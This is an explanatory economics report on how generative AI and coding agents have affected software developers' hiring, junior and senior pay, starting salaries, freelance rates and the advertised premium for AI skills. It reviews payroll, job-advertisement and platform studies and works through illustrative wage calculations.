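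Employers also raised the average experience they required in software job advertisements, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. Almost all of the increase came from employers asking for more experience under the same job title, rather than from a shift towards titles such as "lead engineer".

That helps explain why advertised pay for the same job title grew 4.7% more in AI-exposed occupations in Kennedy's study for Indeed, but the effect is probably modest. If each year of experience adds 4% to pay, an extra 0.34 years adds only 1.4%.

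AI may not have caused the higher requirements. As Westby and colleagues acknowledge, earlier research shows that employers ask for more experience when jobs are scarce, because they can be choosier, and developers' job market weakened sharply in 2023. Mechanical engineers hadn't had the same hiring boom and slump, so comparing developers with them doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of the slump. The change also appeared within months of ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have known how much junior work the tools would replace. The fall was larger at big firms, about 20% compared with 13% at the rest. That could be because big firms adopted AI sooner, but big technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic.

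Employers advertised fewer junior software jobs, even ones that called for AI or machine-learning skills. The monthly number of junior advertisements listing these skills fell from 1,915 in October 2022 to 1,029 two years later, a drop of 46%, while the number of senior advertisements listing them fell by 9%. Communication, problem solving and attention to detail were among the skills that became more common in junior advertisements, compared with their earlier trends.

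### Half a million missing coders

When some firms hire less, others may hire the people they turn away, so only national figures can show whether total employment has suffered. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) used the government's monthly survey of households to count "coders". This group includes developers, programmers, web developers and database administrators, and makes up 3.7% of American workers. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year from 2014 until ChatGPT's release, but has grown by only about 1% a year since.

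Crane and Soto tested whether growth in the number of coders slowed only because coders work in industries that stopped growing. They calculated how many coders there would have been if every industry had kept the same share of coders in its workforce. In software publishing, for example, about 36% of workers are coders, so if a publisher with 100 employees grows to 110, the method predicts that its 36 coders will become about 40. If it still has only 36, something has reduced its use of coders in particular. After this adjustment, growth in the number of coders was still about 3 percentage points a year slower than before ChatGPT.

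Over three years, that amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than would otherwise have existed, or about 9% of the total. Crane and Soto don't take this to mean that 500,000 people are out of work, since many would-be coders will have found other jobs, some of which may also involve code. The result is also compatible with Bessen's growing count of developers, because the number can keep growing while falling further below its old trend. TPRI (2026), Bessen's research group at Boston University, attributes the growth to cheaper and better software.

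Anything that affected coders but not their colleagues could have caused the gap, including the change in the tax treatment of research. But growth slowed by a similar amount in industries with few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less. On a chart, the gap widens mainly from the middle of 2024, which is consistent with AI being the cause, but a statistical test places the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Crane and Soto think the test failed to separate the effects of the pandemic's end from those of AI. About half of their results lost statistical significance when they made the group of coders a quarter larger or smaller. The slowdown is hard to dispute, but AI could account for anything from a small part of it to nearly all of it.

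### Young workers on the payroll

In the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by 10% in the other three. They therefore report a 19% shortfall in the more exposed occupations relative to the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it widened while coding agents were spreading. The 16% decline they reported in November 2025 isn't comparable with the 19% because it came from a statistical model that removed shocks to whole firms.

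Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people had become less likely to lose or leave their jobs in both the most and least AI-exposed occupations, and that the drop was at least as large in the most exposed. The employment gap therefore came from hiring, as it did in the studies of individual firms.

Among young workers, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Education may account for much of this gap. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, it was half as large, at 9 points, and only borderline significant. Employers may have become less keen on young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so comparing only occupations with similar education could remove part of its real effect. The researchers leave both possibilities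 open. They also warn that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

The pattern remains when technology firms and all computer occupations are excluded, which is good evidence that the end of the technology boom isn't the whole explanation. But the 19% isn't an estimate for software developers, who are only one of many groups in the exposed occupations.

The effect of AI on employment also seems to depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude. Employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Software development has been moving from autocomplete, which helps a person write code, to agents that take over whole tasks. If the pattern holds, the effect on junior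 developers could grow.

### The recovery of 2026

Job advertisements for developers have stopped falling. Using Indeed's figures, Crane and Soto report that advertisements dropped by more than half during 2022 and 2023, stayed roughly flat from 2024 and had recently begun to rise. The index stood at 78.3 in 2026, with February 2020 set at 100, so employers were still advertising about a fifth fewer developer jobs than just before the pandemic.

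Juniors have gained little from the increase in job advertisements, since most of the added ones are for senior roles. Carpanelli told Amor that agents may lead firms to look for senior engineers who can specify, review and integrate work, and to rely less on the routine tasks that used to train juniors. Carpanelli therefore thought the earlier finding that junior hiring had increased should be checked with newer data.

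But job advertisements don't always lead to hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. Such postings could account for some of the 2026 recovery in advertisements. The payroll figures, which count people who have jobs, show no recovery for young workers in exposed occupations as of June.

### What fewer junior jobs mean for pay

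We can't infer what juniors are paid now from a fall in junior hiring. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022, though they warn that a more experienced workforce could hide one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little change in pay. They suggest that salaries may be slow to adjust or that AI may raise pay for as many people as it hurts.

Employers have good reasons to change hiring before they dismiss people or change pay. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that dismissals require severance pay, lower morale, and lose the knowledge that helps a firm use AI well. If a firm waits instead, normal turnover shrinks its workforce within a few years. A firm that needs fewer juniors can also hire three instead of five without changing its pay scale.

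None of the four cases in the earlier table of pay and jobs shows jobs falling while pay stays the same. That combination suggests that pay hasn't yet adjusted and that people who would take a junior job at today's salary can't get one. The small model gives a rough idea of how far pay would have to fall. Suppose demand for young workers has dropped enough to cut their employment by 19% at unchanged pay, and as many people want the jobs as before. With an elasticity of demand of 1.5 and an elasticity of labour supply of 1, pay would have to fall by about 8% to bring supply and demand back into balance, and employment would then be 8% lower instead of 19%.

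That 8% shows how steady salaries can hide a large fall in what employers would need to offer. It isn't a forecast for junior developers, because the 19% covers many occupations and both elasticities are assumptions. If salaries for new recruits adjust, they will probably do so through several years of small raises. Westby and colleagues warn that graduates who miss out on a first developer job may earn less for years, because early jobs are where people learn the skills that later employers pay for.

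Hiring fewer juniors today should eventually mean less competition for senior developers, but the effect builds slowly. If a senior career lasts 30 years, each year's recruits eventually replace about a thirtieth of all seniors. If 19% fewer juniors enter for five years, there will later be about 3% fewer seniors. In the small model, with the same elasticities, that raises seniors' pay by a little over 1%. Fifteen years of such hiring would raise it by about 4%, if firms still need as many senior developers by then.

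## Are the wages of new and experienced developers moving apart?

Beginners who find developer jobs have probably fallen slightly behind experienced developers in pay since 2022. Beginners who can't find such a job lose much more. There is still a good argument that the pay gap should grow, because the same AI tool can replace a beginner's work and make a senior developer's work more valuable.

### Textbook knowledge and judgement

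A new computing graduate knows how to query a database and choose a standard algorithm. Economists call this codified knowledge, because people can learn it from books. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words. For example, an experienced developer may know which part of an old program tends to break when someone changes it, or that a client who asks for a new report really wants faster approvals.

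Language models are trained mostly on text, so they contain far more codified knowledge than any graduate has. In Autor and Thompson's terms, they automate a beginner's expert task, which is only supporting work for a senior. If so, they should raise the experience premium, which is the percentage by which experienced workers in an occupation out-earn entry-level workers.

Employment has followed roughly this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while it grew faster among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. They also linked handing whole tasks to Claude with lower employment, and this link was weaker for older workers. These results do not cover pay.

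Some tacit knowledge can also become codified. Teams that use agents write down rules that their senior developers used to keep in their heads, so that the agents can follow them. Agents can also read years of past changes to a program and the discussions about them. As more knowledge is codified in these ways, the seniors' advantage could eventually shrink too.

### The Dallas Fed's wage study

Davis looked for the pattern in pay, starting with industries, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, February 2026). The first row of the table, computer systems design, covers firms that write custom software and run clients' computer systems. The last column adjusts Davis's figures for consumer prices, which rose by about 9% between autumn 2022 and autumn 2025.

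| Change since autumn 2022 | Jobs | Average weekly pay | Real weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design | −5% | +16.7% | +7% |
| Most AI-exposed tenth of industries | −1% | +8.5% | 0% |
| All US industries | +2.5% | +7.5% | −1% |

Some of the rise in average pay in computer systems design comes from a change in the mix of staff. If the 5% of jobs that disappeared had all paid 60% of the industry's average, their loss would have raised the average by about 2%. The mix can also change by more than total employment does. Pave's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)*, which uses the pay-data company's own records, reports that the entry-level share of software engineers fell from a peak of 22.9% in late 2023 to 16.7% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share in senior grades rose from 9.1% to 11.6%. If entry-level engineers earn $90,000, mid-level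 ones $130,000 and senior ones $170,000, that shift raises average pay by about 3%. If the same shift happened across the whole industry, a real rise of about 4% would remain after accounting for it.

Some of what remains may be bonuses and shares. Davis doesn't name the source of the weekly pay figures in the text, and two Bureau of Labor Statistics series could be the source. The bureau's monthly survey of employers leaves out irregular bonuses, while its figures from unemployment insurance records include them, along with stock options in most states. The industry's 7% is a poor guide to a typical developer's raise, because developers' real median pay fell by 3% in the OEWS survey over roughly the same period.

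Davis next compared 205 occupations and found no link between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022. Gains in some occupations could have been offsetting losses in others, so Davis tested whether the effect of exposure depended on an occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced pay exceeds entry-level pay. The premium, calculated from the Bureau's pay estimates, is below 10% for fast-food cooks and above 100% for lawyers.

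| Experience premium | Change in annual wage growth when exposure is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 90th percentile of occupations | +0.2 points |

The first two rows imply a simple formula:

*effect on annual wage growth = −0.28 + 0.0058 × experience premium*

The effect is zero when experienced developers earn about 49% more than new ones. The median developer earns about 53% more than the average starting salary for computing graduates in 2024, which suggests almost no effect. Experienced developers earn more than the median, so the true premium is probably higher and the effect slightly positive. Even the full 0.2 points would add only about $270 to a developer's annual pay in the first year.

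Davis finds that average pay in AI-exposed occupations grew faster where experience already paid well, and concludes that the return on experience is increasing in exposed occupations. The regression doesn't show that increase directly, because it uses the average pay of everyone in an occupation rather than tracking beginners and experienced workers separately.

Changes in hiring could produce that result even if nobody got a raise. Suppose the share of beginners in an exposed occupation falls from 30% to 27% over three years. Average pay doesn't change if experienced workers earn the same as beginners, but it rises by 1.6%, or about 0.5 points a year, if they earn 83% more, which is roughly the 90th percentile by the formula. That is as large as the difference between the top and bottom rows of Davis's results. Changes in hiring can't explain why exposure went with slower growth where experience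 earns nothing extra, so that part of the finding is more convincing, though it isn't about developers.

### Starting salaries

Starting salaries are better evidence because they exclude experienced staff. NACE, an American association of colleges and employers, publishes employers' salary projections each winter and final averages later. The table shows NACE's figures for bachelor's graduates in computing. The 2025 salary is calculated from the 2026 projection and its percentage rise over 2025.

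| Graduating class | Average starting salary | Type of figure | Change on the same measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $91,411 | Final | – |
| 2024 | $88,907 | Final | −2.7% |
| 2025 | About $76,300 | Projected | +2% |
| 2026 | $81,535 | Projected | +6.9% |

The drop from $88,907 to about $76,300 compares a final average with a projection, so it is not a pay cut. The 2.7% fall in computing graduates' starting pay in 2024 is more meaningful, because average starting pay for all graduates rose by 2.2%. Computing graduates therefore lost about 5% relative to graduates overall, though they were still the best paid.

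NACE's *Class of 2026 Salary Projections Are Promising* projects a larger rise in starting salaries for computer science graduates than for any other group of majors, which doesn't fit a collapse in the value of beginners. The projections draw on 150 employers, about a fifth of those asked, and 60% of the 150 planned to hire computer science graduates. The figures cover only base pay and don't show what happens to graduates who get no offer from such firms. An employer that hires two people instead of five may also choose stronger candidates and pay them more.

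The losses look much larger when researchers count all working graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, estimates that after ChatGPT's release, first earnings fell by 13% for graduates from the 10% of majors most exposed to AI. Their chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* (Gioino, 2026) reports that about half the lost earnings came from lower pay within industries and half from graduates moving into lower-paid industries such as restaurants and retail. Even the loss within industries isn't purely a cut in developers' pay, because a graduate who takes a support job at a software firm instead of a developer job stays in the same industry.

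AI is also only one reason these graduates struggled. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports unemployment of about 7.1% among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates, and attributes it partly to the huge number of students who enrolled during the coding boom. More graduates competing for the same jobs would lower starting pay even without AI. Still, a preliminary analysis by the research firm Burning Glass, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that young computing graduates' prospects had clearly worsened but were better than those of most other majors.

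Frank and colleagues used millions of university syllabi to score graduates' courses by how much of the content language models can handle. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with high scores found jobs faster, and those who entered highly exposed occupations had higher pay in their first jobs. This is harder to reconcile with the argument about textbook knowledge, because these graduates should have done worse if AI had made the content of their courses less valuable. The pay figures are Revelio's estimates, based partly on job title and employer, so the result may mean that these graduates got better jobs, not that employers paid more for the same job. The analysis also leaves out anyone who hadn't found a job within three years. Still, a technical education seems to help people get into exposed occupations even when language models can handle much of what it teaches.

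### Junior and senior pay compared

Few sources compare pay at different levels of experience, and they disagree. Azar and colleagues found that starting pay in occupations exposed to AI fell modestly more for junior positions than for senior ones. In the OEWS survey, however, the gap between the lowest-paid and highest-paid developers narrowed, perhaps only because employers hired fewer beginners.

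Some press reports described a much sharper split. In *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs*, Duprey (2026) wrote that employers were squeezing out junior coders while bidding up the pay of engineers who could use AI. Duprey's figures come from Kennedy's study for Indeed, which found that advertised pay for senior jobs had risen since 2021 by 45% in exposed occupations and 28% in less exposed ones. But advertised pay for junior and senior jobs diverged much less when Kennedy measured from 2022.

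Companies that sell pay data report a pattern similar to Duprey's. Pave's *Tech Salary Benchmarks for Employers 2026* attributes the growth in software engineers' pay to senior and principal engineers, and warns that firms that treat all levels alike will overpay juniors and underpay seniors. Pave may well be right, but it sells the data that firms would use to correct the problem.

Pay may also be growing more unequal among new developers. Entrepreneur's *AI Startups Are Battling for Fresh Tech Talent* reports that one recent graduate was offered $400,000. It also cites Levels.fyi data that put median base pay for software engineers at venture-backed start-ups at $200,000, up 25% from 2022. A few very high offers can raise average starting pay even if most graduates' offers stay flat.

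### When code stops proving ability

AI may also hurt beginners by making it harder for employers to tell who is good. Before AI, a well-written program was decent evidence that its author could program. Senior developers can also point to finished products and former colleagues' recommendations, but a graduate may have little to show except code.

If AI makes it harder for firms to judge applicants' ability, it can reduce hiring before it reduces salaries. Suppose half of all applicants would add $120,000 a year to a firm's revenue and the other half $60,000. The firm sets a coding task that 90% of the stronger applicants and 20% of the weaker ones pass. About 82% of those who pass are strong, so they would add about $109,000 each on average. If AI then lets 95% of the stronger applicants and 80% of the weaker ones pass, only 54% of those who pass are strong, and the average falls to about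 $93,000. If a beginner costs the firm $100,000 a year in pay and training, it would stop hiring applicants who pass, even though no applicant has become less productive.

Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, tested a version of this argument with developers at US public companies who contribute to open-source projects, where any employer can see their work. Copilot helps more with some programming languages than others, because language models are trained on much more code in Python, for example, than in Stata, a statistics package. Ye scored developers' exposure to Copilot by the languages they had used before it launched in June 2022, then compared the most exposed quarter with the rest, before and after the launch.

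Senior developers responded by increasing their coding activity about 9.2% more than juniors did, even though other research suggests that juniors have more to gain from AI. Exposed juniors turned to more original projects, which Ye interprets as an attempt to show ability in ways AI couldn't easily imitate. Using LinkedIn records, Ye also found that exposed juniors became 1.44 percentage points more likely to change employers in a given quarter. Among those who moved, the more innovative juniors tended to get promotions, while those who mainly wrote code tended to take lower-ranking jobs.

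There was no such effect on moves within a company, where managers already know how good their staff are, or on seniors' moves. This is the best evidence for the signalling argument, since a general fall in the value of coding skill should also have affected promotions inside companies. But promotions are only a rough guide to pay, and these juniors weren't beginners. Ye split developers at the median time they had been on GitHub, and the average was more than seven years. The study doesn't cover people who haven't had a first job, who are the most likely to suffer from weaker signals.

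Employers may also lose less information than in the coding-task example. Ye cites an experiment with written pitches in which AI reduced evaluators' ability to identify real expertise by only about 4% to 9%. Employers can respond by watching candidates work or hiring from internships, and Amazon has banned AI in its interviews. These methods take more of a senior employee's time than reading a code sample, which makes hiring an unknown beginner more expensive.

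Jack Zemke, a student in Hollingsworth and Forster's report, found another way to show his ability. He sent out hundreds of applications, and employers ignored most of them. An engineering firm hired him after he told one of its employees at a conference about a group project on an AI-powered search tool.

### Who will pay to train juniors?

Davis expects firms to find that AI makes it uneconomic to train juniors through routine work, at least in the short run, but warns that keeping new employees off the career ladder isn't sustainable. Duprey reports that Indeed's chief executive called the situation a "vicious cycle" because employers want seniors but refuse to train the juniors who could become them.

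A firm's reluctance to hire juniors can make sense even if the whole industry loses by it. Suppose a junior costs $130,000 a year, including seniors' time, and produces work worth $110,000. The firm loses $60,000 over three years of training. If it can then pay the developer $20,000 a year less than they add to revenue, it recovers the loss in another three years. But suppose agents can do much of the routine work cheaply, so the junior's work is worth only $70,000 a year. The loss grows to $180,000, and the firm needs the developer to stay nine years after training to recover it, which most firms can't count on.

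Juniors could cover the extra cost by accepting lower pay while they learn, as apprentices often have. In the example, the firm would need to cut a junior's pay by $40,000 a year to be no worse off than before AI. The gap between new and experienced developers' wages would then grow much wider, but firms would train more beginners. Starting salaries have fallen by far less than that, which may be part of why firms have cut junior hiring instead.

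A shortage would appear first among developers with a few years' experience. Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, warned in September 2026 that the industry could run short of mid-level staff within a few years if it doesn't invest in beginners. If firms train 19% fewer juniors for five years, that age group will later have about 19% fewer developers, though the total number of experienced developers will fall by only about 3%. If nobody else could do mid-level work, mid-level pay would rise by about 9% in the small model of pay, with an elasticity of demand of 1.5 and an elasticity of labour supply of 1. In practice, older developers can do much of that work, and agents may take over more of it, so the rise would probably be smaller.

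Students are already responding to the weaker job market. Undergraduate computer science enrolment in spring 2026 was 8.4% lower than a year earlier, according to Gioino. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects students to adjust faster than the few years it took in the past, because AI's effects have had so much attention. If the number of people seeking junior jobs fell by 10%, junior pay would rise by about 4% in the model, offsetting half of the 8% fall that lower demand for young workers would otherwise require. Most students who enrolled in 2026 won't graduate until about 2030, so this boost to junior pay would come late, and the smaller number of graduates would mean still fewer experienced developers later in the 2030s.

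## What do freelance rates and premiums for AI skills show?

Demand for freelance programming has held up better than demand for freelance writing since ChatGPT appeared, but AI-related freelance work pays barely more per hour than other work. Employers advertise far higher salaries for jobs that ask for AI skills, mostly because those jobs also differ in other ways. Learning to use AI tools is therefore unlikely to get a developer a raise nearly that large.

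### Programming held up better than writing

Freelancers agree a new price with each client, so their pay can react to AI sooner than salaries do. For this reason, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied work histories from Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. Their VoxEU article, *Artificial intelligence and its short-term effects on employment*, contrasts Upwork's spot market with the rigid contracts of ordinary jobs. They used difference-in-differences to compare occupations strongly exposed to ChatGPT or image generators with less exposed ones. Freelancers in exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less, according to their summary in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. Earnings per contract therefore fell by about 3%, which could mean lower rates or smaller jobs. The researchers thought ChatGPT's early effects were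 much stronger in writing than in software, as TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* reports, so these figures are weak evidence about programmers' pay.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, instead counted job posts, using about 1.4 million from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared work that AI could automate, such as writing and coding, with work that relies more on manual skills, such as video services. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the automatable work had fallen by 21% relative to the rest. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports separate falls of 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering. Some of the fall in software posts may have come from the end of the pandemic technology boom, which hit developers harder than video editors.

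The automatable jobs that remained were more complex. According to OwnYourAI, an AI vendor that summarizes the paper, their maximum budgets rose by 5.7% and each post attracted 8.6% more bids. Budgets probably rose because clients had stopped posting many of the simplest jobs, rather than because similar jobs paid more. If freelancers had made as many bids as before, a 21% fall in posts would have raised bids per post by 27%. The increase was much smaller, so many freelancers must have bid less often or moved to other work, which would have limited the downward pressure on rates.

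*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reports that Teutloff and colleagues (2025) also found a split. Demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or rose. But the AI boom creates work for people who build AI, so this result may not apply to ordinary programmers.

*AI and Jobs* (Qiao and colleagues, 2023) looks at more typical programming work. It found that after ChatGPT's release, web developers got more jobs and earned more, while translators got fewer jobs and earned less. The paper argues that each occupation has an inflection point, and that better AI helps workers produce more until AI reaches that point, then starts to take work away from them.

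| | Writing and translation | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues: job posts | −30% (writing) | −21% (software and web) |
| Teutloff and colleagues: demand | −20% to −50% | Stable or higher (machine learning and chatbots) |
| Qiao and colleagues: freelancers' jobs and earnings | Lower (translation) | Higher (web development) |

Clients could have posted fewer programming jobs while individual web developers earned more, because freelancers who stay in a shrinking market can win more work if others leave. Qiao and colleagues couldn't check whether total demand for web development had grown, because the platform limited how many records they could retrieve. Where they could check, the number of filled jobs fell in business writing and rose in game development.

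### Did experience protect freelancers?

Hui and colleagues found that experienced freelancers who charged more for better work had the largest losses. However, *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Teutloff and colleagues found higher demand for skilled workers and lower demand for novices among people whose skills complement AI, such as machine-learning programmers. The findings probably differ because clients have less reason to pay for an excellent writer when a cheap one can produce acceptable marketing copy with ChatGPT, but clients who want a working machine-learning system still need someone who knows how to build it.

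AI may also have made it easier for programmers to move between types of programming. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu et al., 2023) found more competition in programming markets, and evidence that ChatGPT let programmers take on tasks they hadn't done before. If a Python developer can now bid for JavaScript jobs, JavaScript specialists face more rivals even if nobody new has learned to program.

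One freelancer surveyed for *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026) wrote that beginners could now do work that once took deep expertise, "sometimes lowering gig rates". The survey covers many kinds of freelance knowledge work and doesn't measure rates.

### After coding agents arrived

All these platform studies cover the early period after ChatGPT's release, before agents could complete whole programming jobs. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures, which the researchers present as descriptive. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, and both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates freelance work.

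Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, web development's share of all Upwork posts fell by 2 percentage points, the largest drop of any category. Scripts and utilities, which are mostly small automation jobs, lost about a quarter of their share. Mobile development gained 2.3 points, reaching 7.8% of posts, and software testing gained 0.6 points. Together, the four categories' share rose slightly. But the total number of posts fell between 2023 and 2025, so a steady share can still mean fewer jobs. Malo and colleagues point out that the platforms' company results can't show whether software work declined either, because the platforms also sell many other services.

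AI agents are good at simple websites and short scripts, so some clients probably make these themselves now. Others may start a project with AI and then pay someone to finish it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh, describes clients who build 60% to 70% of a software project and get stuck, and clients who cite AI when they offer less money. A few interviews can't show how common either practice is, but they suggest that AI can both create programming work and weaken the programmer's bargaining position.

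Finishing someone else's AI-written program mostly means finding what is wrong with it. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that clients see this work as easier and pay less for it, even though finding a bug in code that looks correct can take more skill than writing the code. The argument draws on translation, where freelancers went from translating texts to correcting machine translations. The paper has no data on programmers' rates.

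### Larger jobs at nearly the same hourly rate

Chin and colleagues also compared AI-related posts with other posts. They counted a post as AI-related if it called for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output. The adjusted figures compare posts in the same category of work and the same month.

| AI-related posts compared with others | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price budget | +70% | +52% |
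| Posted hourly rate | +9% | +1.5% |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days | – | +41% |

On these figures, an hourly AI-related contract brings in about 43% more over 90 days, and nearly all of the difference comes from more hours worked. The fixed-price projects are probably larger too. If those projects also take 41% more hours, they pay about 8% more per hour.

The type of contract affects who benefits when AI saves time. Suppose a freelancer charges $50 an hour and AI cuts the work on a website from 40 hours to 20. With an hourly contract, the client pays $1,000 instead of $2,000, and the freelancer has to find other work for the 20 hours saved. With a fixed price of $2,000, the freelancer earns $100 an hour until rivals with the same tools offer to do the job for less.

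None of these studies tracks the same programmers' hourly rates over several years. They show changes in the amount and type of freelance programming work, but not whether rates for the same work have risen or fallen since 2022.

### Where the 62% premium comes from

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* reports that workers with AI skills earn a premium of 62%, and 84% in technology, media and telecoms. PwC advises companies on AI, so it has a commercial interest in large numbers. To calculate the premium, it divides the job advertisements in each sector into those that ask for at least one AI skill and those that ask for none, compares their average advertised pay, and averages the gap across 16 sectors. PwC illustrates the premium with two lawyers who differ only in whether they have AI skills, but it acknowledges that its calculation doesn't adjust for education, experience or location.

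This method can produce a large premium even if AI skills add nothing to pay. PwC's largest figure is 118%, in consumer markets. Suppose a supermarket chain advertises data science jobs at $120,000 and all its other jobs at an average of $55,000. The premium would be 118%, but it would mainly reflect the difference between data scientists and cashiers. Burleigh (2026), in *Workers feared AI would kill jobs. Instead, it could boost their paychecks*, reports a $100,000 pay premium from a similar LinkedIn comparison, in which the average AI job pays about $177,000 and the average non-AI job about $80,000.

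Comparing only developers would remove some of the problem, but AI jobs also tend to be more senior and at richer firms. If a senior job pays 30% more than a mid-level one, and the firm offering it pays 20% more than average, its advertised salary is 56% higher than that of a mid-level job at an average firm. A further 4% for AI skills would bring the total to 62%. Many of the jobs also involve building AI systems, which takes far more training than using a coding agent.

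Estimates that compare more similar jobs are much smaller. Alekseeva and colleagues (2020) estimated an 11% premium in American job advertisements from before ChatGPT, when AI skills mainly meant building AI. The gap in Upwork's hourly rates is 1.5%, and it includes jobs that only require using AI tools.

PwC also classes software developers among "democratised" jobs, in which AI takes over the more expert tasks. Average advertised pay in these jobs rose by 26% between 2021 and 2025, compared with 37% in jobs where AI takes over the simpler tasks. The groups are very broad, with democratised jobs making up 52% of all advertisements. The classification also contradicts Autor and Thompson's view that coding is only supporting work for senior developers. But if PwC is right about developers, its results are much less encouraging for them than the 62% figure alone.

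### What employers offer and workers receive

In Robert Half's *2027 Salary Guide*, 72% of American employers said they were offering higher pay for relevant AI skills, and 42% said they offered more for AI expertise than for other technical skills. Robert Half is a recruitment firm, so it benefits when employers compete for staff. The 72% figure doesn't show how much more employers pay, since one that adds 1% counts the same as one that adds 30%. According to Burleigh, Robert Half expects starting salaries to rise in 2027 by 3.3% for data scientists and by 1.7% across all the occupations it covers. Consumer prices rose by nearly 4% in the year to September 2026. If inflation stays at that rate, even new data scientists will start on lower real pay than those hired a year earlier.

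Indeed, which sells job advertising, surveyed 1,267 employers and 2,541 employees in India for its AI at Work Tracker. People Matters' *New AI hires earn more while existing employees see little pay growth* reports that 66% of the employers said they paid a premium for AI skills. But among existing employees in AI-exposed jobs, 36% said their pay had not changed over the past year and 18% said it had fallen.

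These answers don't show that AI held down pay. The reported figures don't include a comparison with workers who aren't exposed to AI, and the other 46% presumably got a raise. Using AI at work also doesn't make someone a specialist whom employers pay extra to recruit. Still, the survey fits a familiar pattern in which people have to change employers to get the market rate. Azar and colleagues found that American workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to change jobs. Fewer of them may therefore get any premium that employers offer.

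### Why a real premium should shrink

Employers pay extra for a skill only while it is scarce. If a developer needed four weeks of full-time study to learn to work well with coding agents, a 62% premium would repay the lost earnings in less than seven weeks. Nearly every developer would then learn, and the skill would soon stop being scarce. Over a 30-year career, even a premium of less than 1% would cover the lost earnings. Machine learning takes years to master, so a premium for people who can build AI systems could last much longer.

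PwC's premium has instead grown, from 25% to 56% in a single year, according to PwC's *AI is linked to a fourfold increase in productivity growth* (2025), and then to 62%. In Britain it tripled from 11% in 2024 to 34.2% in 2025, according to Employment Hero's *AI Skills Now Pay 34% More in the UK* (2026). A change in which jobs ask for AI skills is a better explanation than a rise in the skills' market value, which is unlikely to triple in a year while more people are learning them.

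Job advertisements could show a rising premium for AI skills while the actual premium disappears. Once employers assume that every developer uses AI, they may stop mentioning it, and the advertisements that still list AI skills will increasingly be for specialists.

A little evidence suggests that simple AI skills have lost value. Chin and colleagues cite earlier Upwork research suggesting that small tasks done with AI have become more common but pay less, while demand has grown for complex work that includes checking AI output. A better test would follow the premium for the same job title at the same firms over several years.

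### How far this applies to salaried developers

In Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, Oxford researcher Fabian Stephany calls online labour markets an early warning system for the wider economy. The warning probably applies most to junior developers, whose tasks are often as small and self-contained as a freelance job. But freelancers face competition from much of the world, so if their rates fell, salaries would probably fall less.

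The premium for AI skills applies to even fewer salaried developers. It may be large for those who build AI systems, but Westby and colleagues found no evidence that these skills had made junior developers broadly more employable.

So far, the amount of salaried work has tended to change more than its price, as on Upwork. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) examines job advertisements after the release of Claude Code 2.0 on September 29, 2025. Firms more exposed to AI agents posted fewer jobs than less exposed firms, but their average posted salaries didn't fall. However, a shift towards senior roles could have kept the average up even if firms offered less for the same work.
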